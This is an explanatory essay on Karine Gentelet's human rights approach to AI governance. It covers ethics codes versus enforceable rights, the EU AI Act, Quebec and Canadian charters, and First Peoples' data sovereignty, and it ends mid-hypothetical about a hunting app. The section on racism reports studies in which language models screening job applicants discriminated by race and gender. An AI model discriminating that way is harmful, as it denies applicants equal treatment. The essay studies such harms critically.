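# Karine Gentelet's human rights approach to AI governance and regulation

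## Who Karine Gentelet is, and how human rights law differs from ethics principles

Karine Gentelet is a professor of social sciences at the Université du Québec en Outaouais (UQO) in Canada. She studies the rights of First Peoples (First Nations, Inuit and Métis) and the social effects of artificial intelligence, and she has long been active in Amnesty International. She argues that enforceable human rights should govern AI and that the people it affects should take part in governing it. In her view, voluntary codes of ethics, which she criticised in a 2021 article with Sarit Mizrahi, are inadequate because nobody can enforce them. Her position is a version of the human rights approach to AI, which relies on people's legal rights, places duties on states and companies, and provides a remedy when someone violates a right.

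### Research and public roles

According to the University of Ottawa's profile *Karine Gentelet*, she studies the recognition of Indigenous peoples' rights, the use of digital technology and AI for social justice, and research ethics in Indigenous settings. She is an associate member of the university's Centre for Law, Technology and Society and leads a project on AI and marginalised populations at the Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal.

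Her criticism of ethics codes does not extend to ethics as such. With the help of three law students, she compiled a directory of guidelines and protocols on digital and AI ethics for the First Nations of Québec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission. According to the University of Ottawa's *A new section on AI and digital in the Toolbox*, the directory is meant for First Nations decision-makers and for researchers who work with their communities. A community can use such a protocol to judge an outsider's project, which is very different from a company writing a code for itself.

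In September 2020 Gentelet won the Abeona-ENS-OBVIA chair on AI and social justice, a visiting post that the École normale supérieure in Paris, the Quebec observatory Obvia and a French foundation had jointly created. She succeeded Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute in New York. ENS-PSL's press release, *Karine Gentelet, nouvelle titulaire de la Chaire Abeona* (2020), gave her term as 2020-2021, while later biographies give 2020-2022.

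As Obvia presented it, Gentelet's project for the chair began from a gap in the research. Scholars often studied what AI does to marginalised groups, but rarely how those groups could take part in governing the data and the systems. Gentelet traced unequal power partly to colonisation, and reported that the people concerned wanted to be "not only consulted, but included in the modes of governance". In her view, they feel the effects first, and developers build the technology without drawing on their knowledge and experience. She argued that democracy requires including them, and that their inclusion is needed to limit bias and discrimination from design through to use. The claim about bias and discrimination is empirical, and a research plan could not yet support it.

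In an article summarised by Obvia, Gentelet and Sandrine Lambert add that many groups stay invisible to digital technologies because they are already marginalised or because no one prioritises their needs. More recently, Gentelet, Lily-Canelle Mathieu and Alexandra Bahary-Dionne studied how marginalised communities use AI and digital tools to gain representation and pursue social justice, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *New article from Karine Gentelet* (2026).

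Gentelet's main public role on AI is now at Obvia, a research network on the social effects of AI and digital technology, where she is scientific director for collaboration with civil society. The ACT Project's page *Karine Gentelet* reported the appointment in November 2023. The post suits her argument because it involves connecting researchers with organisations outside the university. Université Laval first led Obvia, and Quebec's public research funder renewed its grant in 2023 with $15 million for the years to 2028, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed OBVIA's new Scientific Co-director* (2023).

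Gentelet has been involved in Amnesty International for longer than she has worked on AI policy. She described her roles there in a letter of 8 April 2026 applying to rejoin the board of the movement's French-speaking Canadian section, which posted the letter online (Amnistie internationale Canada francophone, 2026). She was the board's secretary from 2009 to 2012, vice-president in 2012, and president from 2012 to 2019. She also served on international groups that reviewed how the movement governs itself, and she now represents the section in the Amnesty Tech collective, which works on technology and human rights. She wrote that growing threats to democracy and the retreat of human rights had left her feeling powerless, and that she wanted to return to more direct activism. The section's *Ordre du jour, Assemblée générale annuelle (AGA) d'AICF* (2026) scheduled the vote for 9 May 2026, but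 it is unclear whether she won a seat.

Amnesty's position on AI is close to Gentelet's, but it is not evidence of what she thinks. Nolan and Maryam (2024), who work in Amnesty Tech's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, called for a human rights-based approach to AI and for human rights organisations to be "in the room" on behalf of marginalised communities. In her chair project, Gentelet went a little further and wanted the communities themselves included.

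### What a legal right adds to an ethics principle

Ethics principles for AI are statements of values that a company or public body adopts by choice and that no court enforces. A typical one commits a developer to fairness or transparency. The Geneva Academy's *Experts Discuss the Role of Human Rights in AI Governance* (2022) puts the number of sets at over 170 by June 2022. The campaign group Access Now, in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, calls the many guidelines that appeared around 2018 "toothless".

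The international lawyer Kate Jones criticises ethics principles in *AI governance and human rights* (2023), a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. She argues that they leave companies that buy or build AI not knowing what standard to meet, and individuals not knowing what standard to expect. Ethics is a branch of philosophy, so many versions of it are possible, and the published sets of principles differ in substance and vocabulary. Jones adds that this variation makes it hard for outsiders to hold anyone to account, and that a focus on ethics may reduce support for legislation. Only about 15 per cent of the sets that mention human rights use them as a framework.

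A legal right has a holder, who can claim it, and a duty-bearer, the state or organisation that must respect it and answers for failing to do so. To be of much use in practice, it also needs a remedy, which is what a person whose right was violated can obtain, such as compensation, a corrected decision or an order to stop. An ethics principle may describe exactly the same value, but the body that adopted the principle also decides what it means, whether it has complied, and what, if anything, to do for the person it has harmed. An ethics code can acquire legal force, for example when a contract incorporates it, but the legal obligation then comes from the contract.

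The holder of a right is usually an individual, but the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also recognises that peoples have a right of self-determination. First Peoples rely on this and on later Indigenous rights instruments. In her chapter for Chatham House, Jones accepts that groups might enforce data rights together, but warns against replacing or supplementing the individual right to privacy with a new group right.

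Jones argues that human rights law has a settled method for handling conflicts between rights. This is a reply to the common objection that rights are as vague as ethics, because terms like "equality" and "privacy" are broad and rights conflict. In a case about peaceful assembly, for example, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, first considers whether the state has interfered with the right. If so, it considers whether the interference was lawful, and then whether it was necessary and proportionate to a permitted aim such as public safety.

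This is a good answer to the charge that rights cannot guide decisions, but a weaker one for a developer who wants to know today whether a product is acceptable. The method settles who decides and by what steps but does not fix the result in advance, and people who share the human rights approach still disagree about results. Amnesty has campaigned for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. In the Chatham House chapter, Jones rejects the broader claim that human rights law forbids all facial recognition, and reads it as permitting a properly constrained system where there are good reasons of safety or security.

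Jones does not want to abolish ethics either. She thinks it can come before regulation and supplement it, but she objects to using either ethics or law as a substitute for the other.

### Treaties and the UN Guiding Principles

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, is the common starting point. The rights it lists include equality, privacy, social security and an effective remedy. Because it is a declaration and not a treaty, states did not take on treaty duties by voting for it.

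Those duties came with later texts. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects privacy and equality before the law, and obliges states to give people an effective remedy for violations. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (1965) defines discrimination by its purpose *or effect*, which matters for AI because a system can disadvantage a racial group even if nobody designed it to. Canada is a party to both.

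When a state ratifies a treaty, international law requires it to keep the commitments it has made to the other parties. Companies cannot ratify human rights treaties, so the duties reach them indirectly, through states. The convention on racial discrimination, for example, obliges each state to prohibit discrimination by private persons and organisations. In Canada, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament or a provincial legislature acts, so someone with a complaint usually relies on a Canadian or Quebec statute, or on the constitution, and uses the treaty to help interpret it. Canada has no general AI statute; the federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), introduced in 2022, never passed.

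For companies the main international text is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. The principles restate the duty of states to protect people against abuse by companies. They then set out a responsibility of companies to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government enforces them. In practice a company should:

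- adopt a public commitment to human rights;
- carry out due diligence, which means assessing the harm its activities do or could do to people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them;
- provide or cooperate in a remedy where it has caused or contributed to harm.

The Guiding Principles say what companies "should" do. They create no new obligations in international law, and a person harmed by a company cannot sue on the basis of them. They are still more demanding than most ethics principles, because a company has to start from internationally recognised rights, rather than values it chose itself, and look for harm to the people who hold those rights. A legislature can also write them into law. In a chapter for Chatham House, Jones expected a proposed European Union directive on due diligence to be "transformative". The EU adopted that directive in 2024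 and then postponed its application.

Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025) summarises a June 2025 panel at which representatives of Google and the telecommunications group Telenor said that their companies' AI principles build on commitments to the Guiding Principles. This blurs the line between the content of ethics principles and that of human rights, but it does not change how either is enforced.

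Governments also make promises that are not legally binding. Digital Watch's *AI governance efforts centre on human rights* (2025) reports that 21 countries backed a joint statement on AI and human rights from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. The statement invokes international human rights law, but those countries' binding duties still come from the treaties they have ratified.

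### A refused benefit

Governments use AI to help decide who receives welfare benefits, and Jones warns that such tools may judge eligibility unfairly. Suppose a woman in Quebec meets every statutory condition for social assistance, but the ministry's automated system refuses her application. The system treats gaps in an applicant's address history as a sign of a false claim, and she has gaps because she, like many of her neighbours, moves between Gatineau and her First Nation's community.

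Suppose first that she can invoke only the ministry's ethics code, which promises fairness, transparency and human oversight. She quotes it in a letter to the ministry. A conscientious official may review the file and reverse the decision. But the official may equally reply that the system is accurate for most applicants and therefore fair, and the code gives her no one else to appeal to. It sets no deadline for an answer and does not entitle her to compensation for the months she went without. The ministry could also amend the code the following week.

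Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, a statute that binds both government and private parties, makes her a rights-holder and the ministry a duty-bearer. The Charter gives people in need a right to the financial assistance provided by law, and it forbids distinctions based on ethnic or national origin that impair the equal exercise of such rights. She can complain to the province's human rights commission, which can investigate and take the case to the Human Rights Tribunal. She would have to show that the address rule disadvantages people of her origin, but not that anyone intended this. The ministry would then have to justify the rule. If it failed, the Tribunal could order it to stop using the rule and compensate her.

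The second route is slower and harder than this outline suggests. She may never learn that a machine scored her application, and the ministry holds the records that would show a pattern. Jones makes the related point that companies rarely publish the errors they find in their AI. Not every wrongful refusal is discrimination, either. If the system had misread her date of birth, she would do better to file an ordinary appeal under the benefits legislation, which she could do whether or not the ministry had an ethics code.

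## Her case against voluntary ethics codes and risk-based rules

In September 2021 Gentelet and Sarit Mizrahi, then a doctoral student in law at the University of Ottawa, wrote a short article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Its original title was *We need concrete protections from artificial intelligence threatening human rights*, and The Next Web republished it as *How 'human rights by design' can save us from AI misuse* (2021). They begin with harms that had already happened. Algorithms had removed religious posts and posts about sexual diversity, surveillance systems had helped track human rights defenders, and other tools had discriminated against Black people when detecting cancers or rating the flight risk of people accused of crimes. Gentelet and Mizrahi then review existing and proposed remedies, from company codes to European legislation,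 and judge them all inadequate. They assert most of their legal claims without much argument, and some are more convincing than others.

### Ethics codes and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Gentelet and Mizrahi object to voluntary codes because ethics is based on values, which differ from person to person, and because nobody can enforce the codes against a company that breaks them. The contrast between values and rights is less sharp than they suggest, so their objection rests mostly on enforcement. As Jones notes in her Chatham House paper, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence puts respect for human rights first among its values, and a standard from the engineers' association IEEE lists the protection of human rights first among its ethical principles.

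They also claim that self-regulation does little more than delay legislation. They give no evidence for this, and Europe is at least a partial counterexample. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019, the Commission proposed a binding law two years later, and the preamble of the law that the EU eventually adopted cites the guidelines. The law might have come sooner without them, and companies have an interest in presenting a code as sufficient, but in this case the guidelines contributed to legislation.

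Their Canadian example is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that federal departments complete before using an automated decision system. Officials answer questions about the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects, and the answers produce a score that places the system on one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. Gentelet and Mizrahi accept that the tool is mandatory but say it works only as a guideline for best practice.

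The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments within its scope to complete the questionnaire. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, brought the directive into effect in 2019. Departments must also publish the results of the assessment, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge a decision. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that fails to meet these requirements.

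Gentelet and Mizrahi's argument is much more accurate for an applicant whom the system has refused a permit. Canadian courts generally treat Treasury Board policies as internal instructions, which do not by themselves give a member of the public a right to sue. The applicant could ask the Federal Court to review the refusal and cite the missing assessment as a sign that the process was unfair, but would have to win on the ordinary grounds of administrative law. The directive also does not cover companies or provincial governments, and the officials who fill in the questionnaire work for the department that wants the system.

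### The European draft and the law that followed

Risk-based regulation sets a system's obligations by how dangerous lawmakers judge its use to be. The European Commission's draft AI law of April 2021 banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. Providers of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing, credit and education, would have to test and document them, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes would have to be disclosed. The draft created no new obligations for other uses and only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct, an instrument Gentelet and Mizrahi had just dismissed.

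They object that under this scheme a company may use a system as long as its operational risks are low, even if the risk to human rights is not. In their view, the approach treats fundamental freedoms as negotiable. They cite Access Now, which made the same complaint in stronger terms on its page *Artificial Intelligence*, warning that the EU would replace rights with "a mere risk mitigation exercise" by companies that have a stake in the systems.

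This is somewhat unfair to the draft. The Commission counted harm to fundamental rights, along with harm to health and safety, as a reason to list a use as high-risk, and most tools for detecting cancer or assessing accused people would probably have qualified. Systems with a low rating still had to comply with anti-discrimination and data protection law. The removal of online posts is a better example for Gentelet and Mizrahi, since content moderation was not on the high-risk list. The EU regulated it separately in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and, in most cases, to give them a way to contest the removal.

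I think the draft had a more serious fault, which is that it gave nothing to the person on the receiving end.

The draft's duties were between companies and regulators. A job applicant screened out by a high-risk system could not use the draft to file a complaint or demand an explanation.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, goes some way to correct this:

- Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they first use it.
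- A person whom a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.
- Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to the supervising authority.

These changes answer part of the 2021 criticism, but they fall well short of a remedy. The authority must take a complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Legislators also added an exemption from the high-risk category that was not in the draft. A provider can declare that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. Access Now objects most to the exemptions for the state.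 The Act frees police and migration authorities from transparency requirements that bind others, even though these bodies have a great deal of power over the people they assess.

Timing also weakens the new protections. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal covers the rights assessment and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and the right to an explanation depends on those rules. Anyone who wants to rely on the assessment or the right to an explanation in late 2026 has to check which timetable applies.

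### The case for grading by risk

Gentelet and Mizrahi do not consider the best argument for risk-based rules, which is that such rules take effect before anyone is harmed. A rights claim usually begins with a victim who has noticed the violation, can prove it and has the money and patience to pursue it. A duty to test a hiring system before its release protects applicants who will never learn that the system exists. It also creates logs and test results that a later claimant needs. Regulators have few staff, and if they gave a spam filter the same attention as a system that allocates welfare benefits, they would oversee both poorly.

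Human rights practice also uses risk to set priorities. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should match the depth of their due diligence to the risk of severe harm, and address the most severe harms first when they cannot address them all at once. The objection to risk-based rules therefore has to be about which risks count, who judges them, and whether a person keeps an enforceable right when the judgement is wrong, rather than about risk assessment itself.

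Gentelet came closer to this version of the objection when she wrote alone. In *Needed*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology (2024), she accepted that rules built on anticipated outcomes "might be a good first step". But she objected that the plans of the EU, Canada and the United States set guardrails for threats officials had foreseen and included no early warning system for what citizens actually experience.

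Her example is software that predicts how students will perform. Developers may check it for bias by gender, race or language, but a 2021 paper she cites found that such tools also pick up less studied differences, such as those between town and country. Rural learners in Brazil may be less fluent in the official language and have poorer access to materials, facilities and teachers. There is too little data on them, so developers fold them into a larger dataset, where their needs go unnoticed. Education is already on the EU's high-risk list, so the law would require an assessment. The example is a good one because the assessor could still miss a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

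### Data protection rights and the reach of the charters

Gentelet and Mizrahi also consider legal rights insufficient on their own. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people control over their personal data and requires companies to respect it. Gentelet and Mizrahi say the regulation has not had the desired effect, because people often cannot exercise their rights in practice and because it does little to teach them why privacy matters even if they have nothing to hide.

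A German case supports the first complaint but also shows its limits. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the credit agency Schufa how it had calculated her score, and Schufa withheld the details as a trade secret. She complained to the data protection authority, lost, and went to court. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies on it heavily. The ruling showed that the right has real force, but it came years after her complaint. Access Now called a proposed regulation on GDPR procedure a missed opportunity to fix wider enforcement problems.

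According to the 2021 article, charters of rights protect people only against governments, so companies developing AI have no obligation to respect fundamental freedoms. This is correct for the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which applies to legislatures and governments, but wrong for Quebec, where Gentelet teaches. Quebec's own Charter also binds companies in matters under provincial authority, and the woman who was refused social assistance could rely on it. It covers privacy, dignity and freedom of expression as well as equality, and a court can add punitive damages to compensation if the violation was intentional.

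The claim is also too broad for the rest of Canada. The Canadian Human Rights Act forbids discrimination by federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and telephone companies, and provincial codes cover most other employers, landlords and shops. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Theresa O'Malley, a sales clerk at the department store Simpsons-Sears, whose religion forbade her to work on Saturdays. The store applied the same schedule to everyone and did not intend to discriminate, but the Court held that a neutral rule can still discriminate through its effect, and that the employer must take reasonable steps to accommodate the employee. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that ranks applicants with an algorithm, since that is also a rule.

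Still, a complainant can lose even when the law fully binds the company. Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, sought training from the aircraft maker Bombardier in Montreal. Bombardier turned him away because American authorities had denied him a security clearance. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada applied the Quebec Charter to Bombardier without difficulty, but rejected the discrimination claim because the evidence did not connect the American refusal, whose reasons were unknown, with Latif's origin. A job applicant screened out by a vendor's secret model could have the same trouble proving discrimination.

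The claim therefore needs to be narrower. Canadian companies must not discriminate, and in Quebec they have further obligations to people. Outside Quebec, someone whose lawful posts are removed by a platform's algorithm will often have no human rights statute to invoke, and complainants anywhere in Canada may lack the evidence to prove what an algorithm did. This correction has little effect on the article's conclusion, which is mainly concerned with whether victims can obtain reparation. But it does mean that policy should focus more on disclosure, evidence and cheaper procedures, and less on extending human rights obligations to companies for the first time.

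### Human rights by design

Gentelet and Mizrahi's remedy is "human rights by design", a phrase they take from existing debates. Developers would consider human rights at every stage of building a system, and companies would keep abuse and exploitation out of their business models. A product's default settings would respect rights without any action by the user. They reason that legislation mostly deals with a technology's side effects after the fact and does not address the assumptions about society that its makers built into it.

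In the definition the authors quote, companies "commit to" human rights by design, but a voluntary commitment of that kind is just another ethics principle. By the standard of the article's opening paragraphs, the approach would fail unless a legislature made it a duty. The authors call for protection in law throughout, so they may well have intended this, but they do not describe such a law.

European data protection law shows that a regulator can punish a bad design choice in itself. The GDPR requires "data protection by design and by default", and in November 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million for breaching that duty, after strangers had harvested Facebook users' details on a huge scale. However, the fine went to the state, and users who wanted compensation had to sue separately. Designers can also protect privacy more easily than equality or free expression, because they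 can collect less data by default, while no default setting guarantees a fair decision about a loan.

### What participation is supposed to do

Gentelet and Mizrahi add that any solution must include citizen participation, since lawmakers otherwise work from guesses about what people need. They returned to this idea in a chapter on "operationalizing human rights through citizen participation" for Régis, Denis and colleagues' collection *Human-Centered AI* (2024). Participation had also been central to Gentelet's work as holder of the Abeona chair. According to Obvia's *Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence Chair 2020-2022*, one strand of her research examined consultation methods and the conditions for a regulatory framework that respects both users and other people affected by AI. The other studied AI projects that communities and civil society groups run for their own populations,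 to draw general principles of participation from how those groups govern their data and systems. She presented her case for citizen governance to a wider public in a January 2022 interview with the computing blog Binaire. According to Obvia's summary, *For a citizen governance of algorithms*, she also argued there for including the social sciences in the development of AI.

Her 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives the clearest account of how participation would work. She regularly speaks about AI and human rights to groups including retirees, teachers, union members and First Peoples, and they all tell her that nobody asks about their experience before introducing a system. Some fear legal action if they protest. Others feel unqualified to ask questions without technical expertise. She replies that people understand the danger of a car without knowing how to repair one.

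She proposes that citizens document harmful effects as they appear. A public body such as the privacy commissioner, given a stronger mandate, would review public-sector AI through dataset audits and mandatory impact assessments, and keep the public informed. People could also go to the courts, which could award reparation and would publicly recognise that a right was at stake. In the Brazilian case, teachers and parents could report that the software misjudged rural pupils, and an auditor would then know to compare its results for rural and other pupils.

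This proposal is much more practical than human rights by design and addresses a weakness of risk-based rules, but it depends heavily on what happens after the report. When Gentelet wrote, Canada's federal privacy commissioner could investigate a department and make recommendations but could not order it to switch a system off. She does not say whether the stronger mandate would include that power. Courts are also expensive. In *A People-Centered Justice Approach to Implementing AI Governance*, Edwards and Cram consider not only judges but also legal aid providers, ombud institutions and community justice workers, who may be easier for ordinary people to reach.

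The evidence that participation works is encouraging but mostly indirect. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* draws on several fields to conclude that public participation, "when done right", helps avert harm from new projects and sometimes leads to the rejection of proposals that a community did not want. But the human rights lawyer Jonathan van Geuns argues in *Beyond the Facade* that participation without legal mandates, long-term funding and enforcement is window dressing that protects the people already in charge. Gentelet criticizes ethics codes on similar grounds, and her criticism also applies to consultations that officials may ignore.

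One way to meet van Geuns's objection is to make participation a right. Land and Wong (2026) argue that the human right to science and technology requires states to let the public take part in decisions about the data and values that go into AI, as well as about its uses. Gentelet relies more on democracy and on affected people's knowledge. This makes a good case for consulting them but leaves the legislature to decide how much power they get. Her later work concentrates on the conditions for doing this well. *Expanding the Democratic Imaginaries and Empowering Civil Society* (Gentelet and Rurka, 2024) addresses what makes participation effective and inclusive. In a 2025 report quoted in Obvia's *Participation citoyenne et gouvernance inclusive de l'IA* (2025), Gentelet and four colleagues ask under what conditions AI in public services can strengthen democracy instead of eroding it.

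Participation may also help answer the standard criticism that the human rights approach is too abstract. In *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, Smuha defends human rights as a moral compass for AI but addresses the criticisms that they are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. People who live with an AI system can say what a right to equality would require of it in their school or benefits office. Consulting them does less to answer the criticism of individualism if the law still lets them bring claims only as individuals.

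### The Paris summit

Gentelet saw the gap between participation and binding rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. She wrote about it for *De l'oppression à l'action* (2025), an issue of Amnistie internationale Canada francophone's magazine. She welcomed that the common good was on the agenda and that civil society was invited alongside states and industry, which she described as fairly new for such a summit. But only a few social scientists were accredited for the Grand Palais, the main venue. Much of the discussion of democracy and citizen involvement took place at side events around the city, including one where she learned how French municipal politicians had consulted residents about using AI for the common good.

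She judged the summit's results "assez limités" (rather limited). Several important states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, did not sign the final declaration. The summit's approach also fell short of what Amnesty asks for, which is a general framework for protecting human rights, with binding measures that require companies to identify and address how their activities affect those rights.

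She wrote that, after the summit, it should be harder to deploy AI that lacks social acceptance or that its makers have not developed responsibly and in the common interest. This is more hopeful than her own argument justifies, because the declaration was not binding, even on the states that signed it. Any such effect would have to come from public pressure. She did see signs of that pressure in France, where she compared the summit's press coverage to that of the Olympics, taxi drivers were discussing it, and the public had begun to ask how AI would affect their rights.

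## Racial discrimination and First Peoples' data: rights of groups as well as individuals

Gentelet had spent several years studying people whose rights were already affected by AI before the French public began to ask how it would affect their own. In November 2021, she and Lily-Canelle Mathieu, then a master's student, published an article on AI and racism in the Canadian edition of The Conversation. Obvia's *How artificial intelligence reproduces and amplifies racism* connects the article to their research on digital projects that try to reverse social inequalities. According to Obvia, they had documented during this research the racist and discriminatory setbacks that digital technologies can cause for already marginalised groups.

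### How AI reproduces and amplifies racism

Gentelet and Mathieu returned to how AI reproduces inequality in *Participation of Marginalized and/or Under-Represented Groups* (Gentelet, Zumstein and Mathieu, 2024), a working paper written with the doctoral student Marie Zumstein. An AI system learns from records that an unequal society has produced, so it can reproduce the inequality or even amplify it. People then tend to trust the output as objective and check it too little, and errors that affect a minority go unnoticed. Gentelet and her co-authors call for an audit of the data before anyone builds a tool and for a human to stay responsible for every decision. They also want developers to consider whether a social or political response would work better than a technical one.

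Amplification is a stronger claim than reproduction, because it means the system treats people worse than the institution did without it. A 2019 Spanish study reported by the Montreal news site Pieuvre.ca supports it in one setting. Algorithms that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend wrongly rated men of foreign origin as high-risk twice as often as men of Spanish origin. Using the same checks, the researchers found that a structured questionnaire professionals already used was generally fair. The algorithms predicted reoffending somewhat better than the questionnaire, so a youth court would have had to choose between accuracy and equal treatment.

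More recent experiments still find bias, though not always in the direction the 2021 article suggests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked leading language models to decide which job applicants to interview, and varied the race and gender that the applications signalled. In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. Every model favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

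A system that only copied past hiring would not do this. Developers may have overcorrected, and EPFL's *The myth of neutrality in Generative AI* (2026), an explainer from the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, lists manual corrections among the places where bias enters. The result is still racial discrimination, and the law forbids it whichever group loses. Companies have since replaced the models in the experiment, so the numbers may not hold for current ones, but a system can still pass a simple fairness test and fail in use.

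Human oversight may not help as much as Gentelet and her co-authors hope. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. Neither the recommendations nor the vacancies were real, but employers should not assume that a human reviewer will correct a biased system.

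Canadian work on racial discrimination by algorithms contains more argument than measurement. Effoduh (2026), in *Black Futures by Design*, argues that opaque algorithms increasingly reproduce the marginalisation of Black communities in criminal justice, employment and financial services. To test this, researchers would need records of race alongside the decisions. Communities that others have long kept records about have reason to worry about who would collect and hold this data.

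### Records that others kept about First Peoples

Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne (2021) examine that experience in *Stratégies des Premiers Peuples au Canada concernant les données numériques*. Their account begins with the explorers, government agents, resource prospectors and academics who recorded Indigenous life for their own purposes. Colonial governments chose the categories and drew the conclusions. For example, officials treated groups' seasonal movement as proof that nobody occupied the land, and used it to justify giving the land to settlers. The state later centralised files on Indigenous people in a separate administration under the Indian Act, the main federal statute governing First Nations.

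Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne argue that these habits outlasted the early colonial period. Statistics Canada's categories long failed to capture the identities of Indigenous people in cities, and left out many who had no formal tie to a reserve. Some communities refuse to take part in the census to assert their sovereignty. Officials and researchers use the incomplete results anyway, which Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne call a form of systemic informational discrimination. However, the refusals are partly responsible for the gaps, and a government that plans housing from census counts may then build too little for these communities, even though they can have good political reasons for refusing.

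The authors write from a "position of allies", supporting First Peoples' claims without speaking for them. They had found Indigenous data projects online but did not name them, because they had not yet made research agreements with the communities that ran them. This restraint is consistent with their argument, but readers cannot check the examples. The authors therefore say only that First Peoples' strategies have the potential to decolonise data governance.

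For them, decolonising information requires institutions outside the dominant system and recognition of the forms of knowledge that the system pushed aside, two requirements they take from the scholar Paola Ricaurte. This goes beyond correcting errors in official files. They write that in several Indigenous traditions, a person exists through relations with other people, animals, land and ancestors, and what one takes must be in proportion to what one gives. If data belong to this web of relations, nobody can separate them from the people they describe and treat them as a free resource, and whoever uses them still has obligations to those people.

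This idea is more demanding than privacy, which mostly concerns whether information about a person stays confidential, and it is harder to turn into a rule. The authors describe hunting within the seasonal cycles so that game can recover, but they do not say what a company would owe for training a model on a community's stories. They expected First Peoples to develop more specific rules for digital data in time. Gentelet has since helped with one such effort. Her 2024 directory for the regional First Nations health commission (CSSSPNQL), *Éthique du numérique et de l'intelligence artificielle*, was preparation for AI guidelines for First Nations in Quebec.

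### OCAP and the UN Declaration

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of an Indigenous people to govern data about its members, lands and knowledge, whoever holds the data. The best-known Canadian version is OCAP, a set of principles that First Nations organisations developed over many years:

- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information.
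- **Control:** First Nations decide how others collect, use and share information about them, at every stage.
- **Access:** they can obtain information about themselves wherever it is, and decide who else may see it.
- **Possession:** they hold the data physically, or have someone hold the data on their behalf, because control is hard to exercise over a server that belongs to someone else.

Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne discuss OCAP as a strategy of First Peoples in general, but it comes from First Nations. Inuit and Métis organisations have their own approaches. They also point to research protocols under which a community negotiates a formal agreement before a study starts and takes part as the researchers' equal. The main public funders of university research support these protocols, which gives academics a strong reason to comply.

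OCAP is not a statute, so a mining company or software vendor that has not signed an agreement can ignore it. By the standard Gentelet applies to ethics codes, OCAP on its own is therefore closer to an ethics principle than to a legal right, although First Nations wrote it.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, offers a firmer basis because it recognises rights that Indigenous people hold both individually and as peoples. These rights include self-determination, control over cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and effective remedies for violations of individual and collective rights. States must also consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.

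The Declaration does not mention data, but *Droit des peuples autochtones aux données* (2025) connects the two by treating sovereignty over data as an expression of self-determination, since a people can hardly govern itself while others control the information it needs. The study is by the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a body of independent experts that advises the UN Human Rights Council. It also endorses the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), an international counterpart to OCAP. Its reasoning is persuasive, but it is not binding on governments.

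The Declaration is also not a treaty. Canada voted against it in 2007, together with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, but later reversed its position. A 2021 statute requires the federal government to take all measures necessary to make federal law consistent with the Declaration. How much a First Nation can enforce directly in court is still contested.

### A harm that individual consent does not prevent

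Suppose forty hunters from a First Nation in northern Quebec use a phone app that records their routes and warns them of thin ice. Each hunter reads the terms and agrees that the developer may combine the routes, remove the names and sell the resulting maps. One route reveals little, but the forty together show where moose gather and which trails lead to the places where families pick medicinal plants.

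A mining company buys the map and has a model estimate how heavily people use each valley. One valley appears almost empty because the people who know it best are elders who do not carry phones. The company submits the estimate to the mine's environmental review as evidence that the project will disturb nobody, repeating the old mistake of treating land as empty when people use it seasonally.

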